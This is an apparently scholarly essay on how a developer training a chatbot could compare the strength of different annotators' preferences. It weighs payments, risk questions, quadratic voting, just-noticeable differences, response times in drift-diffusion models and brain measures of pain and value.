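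If everyone overstated by the same factor, it wouldn't affect k. If Ana and Ben had both overstated by a factor of 3.2, their $10 and $60 would mean real payments of about $3 and $19, and the ratio would still be 1 to 6. But different factors could change the result. With the logarithmic correction, X leads by only 4 to 3, so Y wins if Ana's factor is more than a third larger than Ben's. The developer can't tell from the reviews' averages whether it is. The wide range of ratios comes from different studies, not from different people in one study, but it gives little reason to expect a constant factor.

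The developer could discourage exaggeration by deducting some payments from the annotators' wages. She would then know what Ana and Ben would really pay, but not how much a dollar matters to each of them.

### Accepting a risk

The developer could avoid money by asking about risk. Suppose Ana would accept up to a 4 per cent chance of losing the chatbot for a month in order to get X instead of Y. Ben would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of the same loss to get Y instead of X. If each maximises expected utility, and the loss is equally bad whichever answer they get, then

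$$\text{strength of preference} = \text{highest acceptable risk} \times \text{badness of the loss}$$

Ana's preference of 2 units is 4 per cent of what she would lose without the chatbot, so her loss would be 50 of her units. By the same calculation, Ben's loss would be 150 of his. If the loss is equally bad for both of them, 50 of her units equal 150 of his, so k is 3 and X wins.

The bridging assumption is that losing the chatbot for a month is equally bad for Ana and Ben. It may be wrong if one of them needs the chatbot for work, and the developer can look for signs that it is wrong by repeating the question with a different loss. Suppose that, to get their preferred answers, Ana would accept a 10 per cent chance of having to do an hour's tedious work and Ben would accept a 15 per cent chance. The hour is then a loss of 20 units on each person's own scale. If the hour is equally bad for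 both, k is 1 and Y wins. The hour and the month therefore can't both be equally bad for Ana and Ben.

If many different losses all gave a k of about 3, the developer could be more confident that the result wasn't due to something unusual about Ana's or Ben's situation, but she still couldn't rule out that everything matters twice as much to Ben.

A difference in boldness would also be hard to detect. If Ben hates gambling for its own sake, he may accept only half the risk that Ana accepts for an answer he wants just as much. He would probably do so whatever the loss was, so getting the same result with different losses wouldn't reveal the problem. Arrow and Rawls objected to lotteries for the same reason, but here attitudes to gambling distort the comparison between two people as well as the measurement of each.

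Health economists use a method called the standard gamble. A patient states the highest risk of immediate death she would accept for a treatment that would otherwise restore her to full health. If she would accept up to 10 per cent, her present health gets a score of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Comparing scores between patients assumes that the gap between death and full health is equally large for everyone. But a patient may accept a 10 per cent risk because her illness is severe, or because she has little to live for even in full health.

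### Votes from a fixed budget

Quadratic voting replaces money with an equal budget of credits for each person, often 100. People use the credits to buy votes for or against several proposals. One vote on a proposal costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on.

The squares keep people from spending everything on the proposal they care about most. If every vote cost 1 credit, a voter who thought her votes were equally likely to matter on every proposal would do best to put them all on that one. With squared prices, each further vote on a proposal costs more than the last. She does best to spread her credits until the last one spent on each proposal does her equal good, which makes her votes proportional to her preference intensities. If u_j is how strongly she cares about proposal j, and she spends the whole budget B on n proposals, the number of votes she casts on j is

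$$v_j = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{u_j}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2}}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits to spend on two pairs of answers. In the first pair, Ana prefers X to Y by 2 of her units, and Ben prefers Y to X by 3 of his. In the second pair, Ana's preference is 1.5 of her units and Ben's is 4 of his. The square root in the formula's denominator is 2.5 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Ana casts 10 × 2/2.5 = 8 votes for X and Ben casts 10 × 3/5 = 6 votes for Y, so X wins.

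Using the votes as strengths sets k to 2 by assuming that everyone cares equally about the whole list of questions, so that 2.5 of Ana's units equal 5 of Ben's.

The result also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the developer adds a third pair, which Ana cares about by 6 units and Ben doesn't care about at all. Ana's square root rises to 6.5, so she casts only about 3 votes for X, while Ben still casts 6 for Y. Y wins and k falls to 0.77, although neither has changed their mind about X and Y.

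Lalley and Weyl claim in *Quadratic voting* that the method maximises welfare if people value votes in proportion to how much they value changing the outcome. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) gives a more specific condition, that voters agree on how likely one more vote is to change the outcome. That chance is tiny in large elections, and Kaplow and Kominers argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (2017) that people who turn out for reasons other than changing the outcome may cast very different numbers of votes than the theory predicts. Even if everyone voted as the theory predicts, the outcome would maximise a sum of utilities only if a credit were worth the same to everyone.

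In the original version, people could buy votes with real money, which brought back the problem of income. Partly for that reason, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) used artificial credits in *Quadratic voting in the wild*. They asked registered American voters about ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage and banning abortion. One group of 1,095 people used an ordinary seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", and another group of 1,048 had 100 credits each to spend. People with credits revised their answers five times on average, compared with once for people using the scale, which may mean they took more care.

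Quarfoot and colleagues then asked which issues people wanted more information about, so that they could take action. Of those who had chosen the strongest support on the ordinary scale, 42.3 per cent wanted it, compared with 42.8 per cent of those who had cast three or more votes in favour. But the votes also distinguished among these supporters, since people who had cast four or more were more likely to want information than people who had cast three. Wanting information is a weak sign of caring, because people only had to tick a box. Fewer people than expected cast no votes on an issue, perhaps because some spent their leftover credits on issues that didn't interest them.

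Later experiments compared votes with actions in which people gave something up. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) summarises one in which people could win $35 and said how much of it they would donate to each of several causes. Their votes matched their donations better than ordinary ratings did. In a preliminary follow-up, neither a budget with ordinary prices nor squared prices without a budget did noticeably better than ratings. This fits the theory that people need both a spending limit and a reason to spread their spending.

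*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) reports a larger test with 3,551 Americans. People could donate part of a possible $100 prize to groups on either side of the debates about guns and immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage. Votes predicted donations clearly better than ratings did. Writing to senators was at least twice as strongly related to votes as to ratings, though the smaller sample made those estimates less precise.

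These results compare people with one another. Someone who casts five votes for gun control is likely to donate more to that cause than someone who casts two. A donation of $20 may be a bigger sacrifice for Ana than for Ben, but writing a letter takes time rather than money, so income is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Cavaillé and colleagues also found that the share of women rose with the number of votes cast for equal pay, whereas on the ordinary scale nearly everyone was strongly in favour. If votes track who stands to gain from a policy, they probably also reflect, at least in part, how much people care about it.

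Votes are therefore better evidence than ratings about which groups care more about an issue, but they don't show how strongly one individual cares compared with another. Cavaillé and colleagues define preference intensity by how likely a person is to take costly action, and that likelihood also depends on the person's money, free time and belief about whether writing letters does any good. They ask whether we can reasonably assume that two people who both cast three votes care equally, and they treat this as an open problem for most ways of measuring opinion.

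Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested whether quadratic voting raises total welfare. They asked 647 Californians how they would vote on four propositions and had each person divide 100 points among them by importance. About half of the participants then voted under a simplified quadratic system. Casella and Sanchez used these answers to simulate 10,000 sets of elections. On a scale where random decisions score 0 per cent and the best possible decisions score 100, quadratic voting averaged 98 per cent and majority voting 94, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Quadratic voting lowered total welfare in 31 per cent of the simulations in which it let a minority win.

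Casella and Sanchez measured welfare by the points, however, and everyone had 100, so a person who cared deeply about all four propositions counted for as much as one who barely cared about any. They say that the points show only how strongly a person feels about each proposition relative to the others. Their result therefore shows how well one equal budget reproduces another, and it would have been the same whatever the true exchange rates between people's points were.

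A budget for annotators would have the same limitation. Whitfill and Slocum suggest combining payments with a fixed budget in future work, which would suit their aim of comparing prompts for one developer. But if preferences were summed across people, an annotator whose batch contained only spelling mistakes would have as much influence as one whose batch contained dangerous medical advice. Giving everyone the same batch would solve that problem, but an annotator who didn't care about any of the answers would still have 100 credits to spend on them.

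The developer could let annotators exchange unspent credits for a shorter shift. An annotator would then spend credits only if she cared more about the answer than about leaving early. The developer could infer from the votes how many minutes each person would give up for an answer, and could calculate k if a minute were worth the same to everyone. That assumption may be more accurate for minutes than for dollars, because everyone has 24 hours in a day, but an annotator with a second job or a sick child may value ten minutes far more than her colleagues do.

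## Consistency of choice and speed of response

People hesitate, make mistakes and overlook small differences, and they probably do so less when they care more. Jevons's argument leaves this out because it assumes that people always choose what they prefer. If Ben's feelings became twice as strong and nothing else about him changed, he might pick his favourite answer more reliably and quickly. His mistakes and hesitations could therefore provide evidence of a difference that payments and votes can't reveal.

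### Counting just-noticeable differences

In 1881 Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count the same for everybody and for every kind of pleasure. He called this "a first principle incapable of proof". Psychologists had studied similar thresholds for physical sensations since the 1830s. A just-noticeable difference in weight, for example, is the smallest increase a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75 per cent.

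Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, apply the idea to choices. They start from an example that R. Duncan Luce gave in 1956. Nobody can taste one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between no grains and one, between one and two, and so on. If indifference carried over from each pair to the next, she wouldn't care how much sugar she got. Luce avoided this conclusion by giving each person a threshold, δ. She prefers x to y exactly when

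$$u(x) - u(y) > \delta$$

If we double her utilities, we also have to double δ for the formula to predict the same choices. The number of thresholds between two options therefore stays the same, so we can count them without choosing a unit.

To count them for a chatbot's answers, the developer could write a series of drafts that gradually turn Y into X. Suppose Ana notices two improvements along the way, and Ben notices three in the other direction. Ana's gap is 2 of her units and Ben's is 3 of his, so each has a threshold of one unit. If a just-noticeable difference is worth the same to both, the exchange rate is

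$$k = \frac{\delta_{\text{Ben}}}{\delta_{\text{Ana}}} = 1$$

and Y wins.

The bridging assumption gives sensible results in some cases. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and a building, while another driver may not. Someone who is starving notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth. Counting just-noticeable differences therefore supports reserved parking for disabled people and higher taxes on the rich, policies that most people favour.

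### Two arguments for equal thresholds

Edgeworth took the principle as given, but later economists derived it from other premises. One of them, Yew-Kwang Ng, explains his 1975 argument in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Its main premise, for an even number of people, is that an option is better for society if at least half of them prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. The rest may lose a little, as long as they don't notice.

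Suppose half the people gain and the other half lose, each by an amount just too small to notice. Society would be better off if the gains were slightly larger, because people would notice them, and worse off if the losses were slightly larger. So if social welfare changes smoothly, the original gains and losses must leave it unchanged.

Suppose two of four annotators, Ana and Ben, gain this amount while the other two, Cara and Dan, lose it. Then Ana and Cara gain it while Ben and Dan lose it. Ben and Cara are back where they started, Ana has gained twice and Dan has lost twice. Neither step changed social welfare, so Ana's gain must count for as much as Dan's loss. The same argument works for any other pair, so social welfare must be the sum of everyone's utilities, each measured in units of that person's own threshold.

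Argenziano and Gilboa wanted a premise that doesn't involve counting people. Theirs, which they call Consistency, concerns changes to one person's goods while everyone else's stay exactly the same. Society prefers such a change to Ana's goods when she does, and is indifferent when she is. Society also has a threshold of its own, δ₀. When Ana gains exactly one just-noticeable difference, she is on the verge of preferring the change, so society must be too, and social welfare W rises by δ₀. Because this is equally true of Ben, whatever the others have,

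$$W = c + \sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i$$

where c is a constant. The formula holds for allocations that differ by whole numbers of thresholds for each person. The smaller someone's threshold is, the more each unit of her utility counts.

Argenziano and Gilboa disagree with Ng about which premise is easier to accept. They object that his would let society take a cent from someone who doesn't notice the loss and give it to someone who notices the gain, which feels like deception. In a 2024 reply, Ng points out that their own formula approves the same transfer. He also notes that Consistency is plausible only if people care about nothing but their own goods and if nothing they share changes. People share a trained model, since the developer can't give Ana X without changing Ben's answer. Ng suggests holding other people's utility fixed instead of their goods. The proof still works,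 but he concedes that data on what people buy would no longer be enough to make the comparison.

Neither argument shows that a just-noticeable difference (jnd) feels the same to Ana and Ben. Ng's premise lets a noticeable gain to any half of the population outweigh an unnoticeable loss to the rest. Someone who thinks a jnd feels larger to Ben than to Ana has no reason to accept that premise. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that Consistency implicitly treats different people's thresholds as equal, and they describe it as "one person, one jnd". If society could prefer changes too small for the individual to notice, the formula would allow other weights.

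Ng claims in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* that the method gives comparisons an objective basis. Anyone can repeat the count of thresholds, and the result could differ, but the equal value of the thresholds is still an assumption. He also notes that the method must account for duration, since a barely noticeable annoyance that lasts an hour is presumably worse than one that lasts a second.

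Argenziano and Gilboa themselves describe a case in which the principle seems unfair. A connoisseur and another person are to divide an exquisite bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur perceives many differences between the wines and the other person doesn't, so the principle gives the connoisseur the better bottle. This seems wrong to them because the other person could also learn to appreciate good wine, perhaps by drinking some. In a model with several periods, society might give him good wine now so that he can enjoy it more later.

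That may answer the complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that someone who notices more differences between wines enjoys them more. A connoisseur can tell twenty wines apart and be bored by all of them. Edgeworth could reply that he meant differences in pleasure, which this connoisseur wouldn't feel. But the developer can only see how reliably someone picks one answer over another, and an editor may reliably pick the answer without a misplaced comma even if he hardly cares about the comma.

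### Scores in units of inconsistency

A Bradley–Terry score has the same limitation. Suppose the developer fits the model to each annotator's choices separately, which avoids the further problems of fitting one model to everyone. Let s be how strongly an annotator prefers one answer, on a scale that is the same for all people, and let τ be how much chance affects her choices. The probability that she picks the answer she prefers is then

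$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s/\tau}}$$

The gap between the fitted scores is s/τ, so the model measures the strength of her preference in units of her own inconsistency.

Suppose Ana prefers X with a true strength of 4 and Ben prefers Y with a true strength of 3, but Ana's choices are twice as noisy (τ = 2 for her and 1 for him). Ana picks X about 88 per cent of the time, and Ben picks Y about 95 per cent of the time. The fitted gaps are 4/2 = 2 for Ana and 3/1 = 3 for Ben. Adding up these gaps favours Y, although X should win because Ana's preference is stronger. More choices would make the two estimates more precise without correcting them, because a person who preferred X with a strength of 2 and a noise of 1 would pick it exactly as often as Ana does.

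In the model, someone picks their preferred option 75 per cent of the time when the gap between the two options' scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points. That gap is one just-noticeable difference, so Ana's fitted gap is about 1.8 just-noticeable differences and Ben's is about 2.7, again a ratio of 2 to 3. Anyone who fits scores to each person separately and then adds them is applying Edgeworth's principle, perhaps without realising it.

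For these fitted scores, the correct exchange rate is the ratio of Ana's noise to Ben's. Here k is 2, and X wins whenever the ratio is above 1.5. But Ana's choices may be noisy for reasons unrelated to how much she cares, such as being tired or reading in her second language.

The developer could look for such causes with questions that have a right answer, such as which of two grey circles is darker. If Ana made more mistakes than Ben on these too, weak preferences about chatbots couldn't explain those mistakes. To correct her scores, the developer would have to assume that whatever makes her choices about circles noisy also affects her choices between answers. It might not, since poor eyesight would cause mistakes about circles but not necessarily about jokes.

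Comparing two of Ana's own gaps is safer, because the same τ usually applies to both. But τ may still vary with the question, as Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of spelling mistakes with dangerous medical advice suggests.

### How a decision takes time

Fitted scores can't distinguish a weak preference from a careless choice, but the time a person takes to choose may help. Psychologists often describe decisions with the drift-diffusion model. As Ana compares answers X and Y, a running total of evidence starts at zero, rising with evidence for X and falling with evidence for Y. She picks X if the total reaches an upper boundary, b, and Y if it reaches −b. The total moves at a constant average speed, v, called the drift, which represents the strength of her preference. Random noise also moves the total up and down.

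When Ana strongly prefers X, the drift carries the total quickly to the upper boundary. When she hardly has a preference, the total wanders until a run of jolts carries it to either boundary, so she takes longer and her choice is close to random. The more cautious she is, the farther apart the boundaries are, which makes her slower but more reliable because the jolts have more time to cancel out. On one interpretation, she is learning from unclear signals which answer is better, and she stops when more certainty isn't worth the wait. An annotator in a hurry would therefore set the boundaries closer together.

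With jolts of a standard size, the probability of choosing X and the average decision time are

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as bv increases from zero. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of g = 2bv. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that choices alone therefore determine only caution multiplied by strength. A careless person with a strong preference can choose just like a careful person with a weak one. The average time separates the two, since combining the formulas gives

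$$v = \sqrt{\frac{(g/2)\tanh(g/2)}{E[T]}}$$

Suppose Ana's choices are noisier than Ben's only because she stops sooner. Her strength is 0.4 and his is 0.3, a ratio of 4 to 3, while her boundary is 2.5 and his is 5. The fitted gaps are still 2 and 3, but Ana takes 4.8 seconds on average and Ben takes 15.1. Putting these times into the last formula gives strengths of 0.4 and 0.3, so the developer now correctly picks X.

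Response times are also useful when a person's choices are almost perfectly reliable. If Ben's strength rose from 0.6 to 1.2, his chance of picking his favourite would rise from 99.8 per cent to nearly 100, and the developer would hardly see the change in a hundred choices. But his average time would fall from 8.3 seconds to 4.2. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports a similar benefit in Li and colleagues' 2024 work on programs that repeatedly ask a person to choose between two options. The programs needed substantially less data to learn the person's preferences when they used response times as well as choices.

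### Different people, different baselines

The correction worked for Ana because only haste made her inconsistent. The table compares this explanation with two others. In every row, Ana's true strength is 0.4, Ben's is 0.3, and Ana picks X 88 per cent of the time. The estimates come from the formula above, which leaves out reading time and assumes that jolts are the same size for everyone.

| Why Ana differs from Ben | Ana's average time | Estimated strength, Ana | Estimated strength, Ben | Winner |
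|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stops sooner | 4.8 seconds | 0.40 | 0.30 | X |
| She stops sooner and needs 5 seconds more to read | 9.8 seconds | 0.28 | 0.30 | Y |
| She is as cautious as Ben, but her jolts are 1.4 times as large | 9.5 seconds | 0.28 | 0.30 | Y |

The developer may be able to correct for reading time, because it sets a minimum on how fast anyone can respond and so changes the pattern of response times as well as their average. Echenique and colleagues give a method for estimating both the boundary and a fixed reading time from many responses. If Ana made enough choices, the developer could use the method to estimate hers, although her reading time would vary with the length of the answers.

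The size of the jolts is harder to deal with. If we multiply Ana's drift, boundary and jolts by the same number, the total reaches the boundary at exactly the same moments, so her choices and response times are unchanged. This is Jevons's argument with the jolts scaled up too. If Ben's feelings doubled, the developer could detect the change if his jolts and boundary stayed the same, because he would become faster and more consistent, but not if they doubled as well.

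Speed and consistency therefore give a value for k only if we assume that the jolts are equally large in both people. Harsanyi's rule against unwarranted differences supports this assumption as a default, but supports it less strongly for people who already differ, as Ana and Ben do. Assuming equal jolts is still narrower than assuming equal capacity for satisfaction. It also allows one person to care more than another about everything, which an equal budget of votes rules out.

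### Using response times to train models

Echenique and colleagues argue that response times provide the comparisons of utility needed to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) had used response times to infer people's rankings. Echenique and colleagues instead estimate the average strength of preference in a crowd of anonymous annotators, each of whom may have made only one choice. They count a choice of X as positive and a choice of Y as negative, give each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, and average the results. For very fast choices, halving the time roughly doubles the weight.

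Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true average as the number of annotators grows, provided that everyone has the same decision boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. One choice per person isn't enough to tell whether a fast annotator is hurried or decisive, so someone who rushes because she wants to go home is given more weight, as if her preference were stronger. The comparison between people therefore depends on the assumption of equal caution as well as on response times, and Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

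The test of the response-time method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The aim was to estimate how the group, on average, traded money against delay. Each estimate was scored by how closely its direction matched the target, with 1 as a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method scored about 0.998, while fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. But the target was itself an average of Bradley–Terry scores fitted to each person. Those scores measure each person's preferences in units of that person's own inconsistency, so the test can't show that the method weights people correctly relative to one another.

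*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how a model could adapt to new types of annotator from a few examples of their choices. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough, and shows how adding response times solves this problem. But it makes the same kind of assumption as the previous proposal. It sets the boundaries at plus and minus one half for every type of person, so a difference in caution would look like a difference in preference.

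*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. It therefore doesn't need to assume that a five-second response indicates the same strength of preference in different annotators.

*ResponseRank* used simulations based on the drift-diffusion model to measure how well the estimated sizes of the gaps between options correlated with their true sizes. The comparisons came in five groups, which could stand for five annotators.

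| Method | Same speed in every group | Different speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Times ranked across all groups | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Times ranked within each group | 0.56 | 0.56 |

When people's response speeds differed in the simulation, ranking everyone's times together worked worse than ignoring response time. Ranking times within groups still helped, but all the groups had the same preferences. The simulation shows that the method can recover the relative sizes of preference gaps on one scale, but it doesn't test whether the method can be used to identify which of two people cares more.

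*ResponseRank* also tests the method on MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 people compared language models' answers. Response times were not a useful sign of preference strength there, but the method did improve the reward model when it used agreement among annotators instead. This suggests that the problem was with the response times rather than the method. The annotators had also rated the strength of their preferences and explained their choices, which may have obscured how long they spent deciding.

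A developer could time the choice separately from the other questions. Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets don't yet include response times, but that recording them would take very little work. For answers of similar length, the times could help the developer judge whether Ana cares more about accurate medical advice or a good joke, as long as Ana is equally careful with both.

To compare Ana with Ben, the developer might divide each person's response times by that person's average to adjust for differences in baseline speed. This may help if Ana is simply a faster reader, but if she is faster because she cares more about every answer, it removes the difference the developer wants to measure.

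## Measurements of brain and body

The developer could measure what happens in Ana's and Ben's bodies rather than how they behave. Harsanyi's causal approach assumes that the same psychological laws hold for everyone, but people's choices don't determine the scale of those laws. If a particular brain process produces a feeling, the size of that process might show how strong the feeling is, whatever the person chooses or reports.

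Pain is the best-studied case, because researchers can apply the same heat to two people, ask how much it hurts, and compare their brains.

### Pain within one person and between people

Coghill, McHaffie and Yen (2003), in *Neural correlates of interindividual differences in the subjective experience of pain*, scanned 17 healthy volunteers while a device heated a patch of skin on the leg to about 49 degrees Celsius. According to a Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center press release, *Brain Imaging Confirms that People Feel Pain Differently* (2003), the least sensitive person rated the pain at around 1 out of 10 and the most sensitive at almost 9. People who reported more pain had more activity in two areas of the cortex, one involved in sensing a pain's location and intensity and the other in its unpleasantness. Activity in the thalamus, which passes on pain signals from the spinal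 cord, differed little between people. Coghill suggested that similar signals reach everyone's brain and that the differences arise there. He also thought the scans confirmed that people's reports were accurate.

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, used activity across many brain areas to predict how much pain people reported. They measured this activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. From scans of 20 people, a program learned a weight for each small cube of brain tissue, so that the weighted sum of activity predicted the pain ratings. They call this pattern of weights a neurologic signature. When they predicted each person's ratings with weights learned from the other 19, the average error was about one point on a nine-point scale, and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.74.

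The signature also worked in new groups. Among 33 people in a different scanner, it correctly classified 93 per cent of painful conditions and 93 per cent of merely warm ones. In 40 others who had recently been through a painful breakup, it distinguished heat from the sight of their former partner 95 per cent of the time. In 21 people, a strong opioid reduced the signature's response by 53 per cent, whether or not they knew they were receiving it.

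But these results mostly concern differences within one person. In the first group, Wager and colleagues adjusted the temperatures until each person rated them 1, 3, 5 and 7, which removed most of the differences in sensitivity before the scan. The signature was most accurate at identifying the more painful of two conditions from scans of the same person. As Wager and colleagues point out, this test doesn't require people to use the rating scale in the same way. A similar test could therefore show the developer which answer Ana likes better, but not whether she cares more than Ben. Even within one person, the signature was hardly better than chance at distinguishing mild temperatures, and a chatbot's answer presumably causes a much fainter reaction than hot metal.

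In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), including Coghill, tested whether differences in reported pain between people match differences in their brain activity. They applied 48-degree heat to 101 people, whose pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10. Wager and colleagues' signature responded to the heat in all of them, and its response rose by about 0.6 standard deviations when the temperature went from 47 to 48 degrees in the same person. But across people, the correlation between the strength of the response and reported pain was only 0.002. With a sample of this size, a true correlation much above 0.2 is unlikely. A new model trained on these people's scans reached a correlation of only 0.13, which could easily be chance.

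The earlier result came from comparing the six most sensitive people with the six least sensitive, and Hoeppli and colleagues suspect that such a small comparison was misleading. Their experiment also differed in using shorter bursts of heat and a different scanner. But their scanner could detect some differences between people. When 97 of the participants heard a loud tone, those who rated it as more intense had more activity in the part of the brain that processes sound.

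Recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) show a similar split. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, gave 161 people brief laser pulses on the hand. A formula based on brain responses explained 14 to 17 per cent of the variation in average pain ratings between people. It still worked for the same people four weeks later, but explained almost nothing in a second group of 111 people. The formula for moment-to-moment changes in one person's ratings did carry over to the second group, although it had explained only about 8 per cent of those changes in the first. The formula for differences between people may have failed partly because the strength of the pulses was adjusted to each person in the second group, while everyone in the first group received the same pulses.

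### Brain signals of economic value

Most research on pain measures how strong a feeling is, whereas the developer wants to know how much more someone values one answer than another. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, tried to measure such values from the brain. They studied how a group should decide whether to buy something that benefits all its members, such as a security guard for a block of flats. The guard is worth hiring if the total value to the members exceeds the cost. But if people who report higher values pay more, everyone has a reason to understate their own.

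In each of 50 rounds, a participant learned that an imaginary good was worth either $0 to $2 or $8 to $10 to her. She would receive that amount if the group bought the good. A scanner recorded her brain activity while she looked at the figure, and a program later used the recording to predict whether her value was high or low. She also reported whether it was high or low, and her tax went up if her report differed from the prediction.

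The program guessed correctly 60 per cent of the time in a preliminary experiment with 14 people, and 56 per cent of the time (standard error 4 points) in the main one with 10. Random guessing would have been correct 50 per cent of the time. Participants still reported truthfully in nearly every round, because they believed the program was accurate enough to make lying unprofitable. Their groups achieved 93 per cent of the greatest possible gain, compared with 23 per cent for the best comparable rule without brain data.

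The method gives people a reason to be honest about their values, but it doesn't show how to compare one person's values with another's. Krajbich and colleagues assigned the values in dollars, so a correct guess shows how many dollars the good is worth to someone, not how much a dollar matters to her. The program also learned to read each person from her own other rounds, after rescaling her brain activity to run from 0 to 1, so its guesses would have been the same if all her signals had been twice as large. More scanning would make the guesses more accurate. If each guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 25 independent guesses is right about 85 per cent of the time. But greater accuracy wouldn't show how much a dollar matters to each person.

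Values that people already hold may be harder to measure from brain activity than values an experimenter assigns. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015) found no clear correlation between what people said they would pay for environmental projects and activity in the brain areas usually associated with value. One explanation it considers is that different people use different neural mechanisms to judge such projects. If annotators also use different mechanisms to judge answers, the developer has no single brain signal to compare between them.

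### The calibration problem

To measure a feeling with a brain signal, researchers first have to find out which signal goes with the feeling. They do this by comparing signals with what people report or choose. This creates a calibration problem, because the signal can take on the scale of those reports or choices.

Suppose the developer scans Ana and Ben while they rate hundreds of answers, then trains a separate program for each person to predict their ratings from the scans. Ana's program predicts 60 for X and 40 for Y, and Ben's predicts 60 for X and 90 for Y. Ana's gap of 20 favors X and Ben's gap of 30 favors Y, so Y wins, as it did when the developer added up the ratings without the scans. If Ana uses the slider more cautiously than Ben, their programs' predictions will reflect that difference.

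Training one program on many people avoids part of the problem. Because Wager and colleagues applied weights learned from other people, a new person's habits with the scale couldn't affect her score. The score estimates what a typical person with her brain activity would report. But researchers check its accuracy for her by comparing it with her own report. When Coghill and colleagues found that scans and reports agreed, Coghill took this to confirm the reports. Hoeppli and colleagues found that scans and reports disagreed, and they trusted the reports and doubted the scans. Neither team used a scan to correct anyone's report.

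Hoeppli and colleagues had other grounds for trusting the reports. Starting from 43 degrees, people who reported little pain needed a larger rise in temperature before their ratings reliably went up. If they had only used a narrower part of the scale, the random variation in their ratings would have shrunk too, and a rise should have shown up as readily as in anyone else's ratings. Less sensitive people therefore probably differed in more than their use of numbers. However, this evidence only shows how large a rise each person needed to notice it, and a barely noticeable rise may add more pain for one person than for another.

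The same limit applies to a more successful comparison between people. *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* (Zhang, Geng and Hu, 2025) used EEG data from 633 people to study the gap between each person's ratings of a weaker and a stronger laser pulse. This is closer to the developer's problem because it concerns a gap between two experiences. In three groups of more than 100 people each, people whose brain activity became more variable with the stronger pulse tended to report a larger gap. The correlations were 0.43, 0.34 and 0.41, so brain activity accounted for 12 to 18 per cent of the variation in the reported gap.

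Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the size of the gap with how reliably a person rated the stronger pulse above the weaker one. This measure is largely unaffected by a person's rating habits because it doesn't depend on how widely she spreads her ratings. But it measures the gap relative to her own inconsistency, so it has the same limitation as a Bradley–Terry score.

What a signal measures also depends on which outward sign researchers fit it to. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) tested whether existing brain signatures of pain could predict people's facial expressions during painful heat. They couldn't, and a new signature fitted to facial expressions had little or no overlap with them. A signature fitted to people's pain ratings and one fitted to their facial expressions could therefore rank two people's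 pain differently. The scans alone wouldn't settle which ranking to use, because researchers would first have to decide whether ratings or facial expressions are the better guide to pain.

### One mechanism in everyone

A defender of brain measures can reply that physicists once had the same problem with heat. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sensations of warm and cold, but physicists later came to trust thermometers over those sensations because they understood how thermometers worked. Likewise, if one mechanism produces pain in everyone, equal brain signals are a reasonable guide to equal pain, even when two people's reports differ.

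There is good evidence for a common mechanism. The signature learned from 20 people worked in others, and all 101 participants in Hoeppli and colleagues' study showed it. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) describes its patterns as consistent across individuals and notes that the signature followed reported pain more closely than heat. Under Harsanyi's rule against unwarranted differences, we would then assume, until we learn otherwise, that equal signals mean equal pain.

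A mechanism that everyone shares can respond more strongly in one person than in another. Everyone's heart beats faster when they run faster, but one runner may reach a pulse of 150 at an easy jog and another only near their limit. Pain seems to be similar, since brain signals track changes in one person's pain much more reliably than differences in pain between people. We therefore have some reason to doubt that equal signals mean equal pain.

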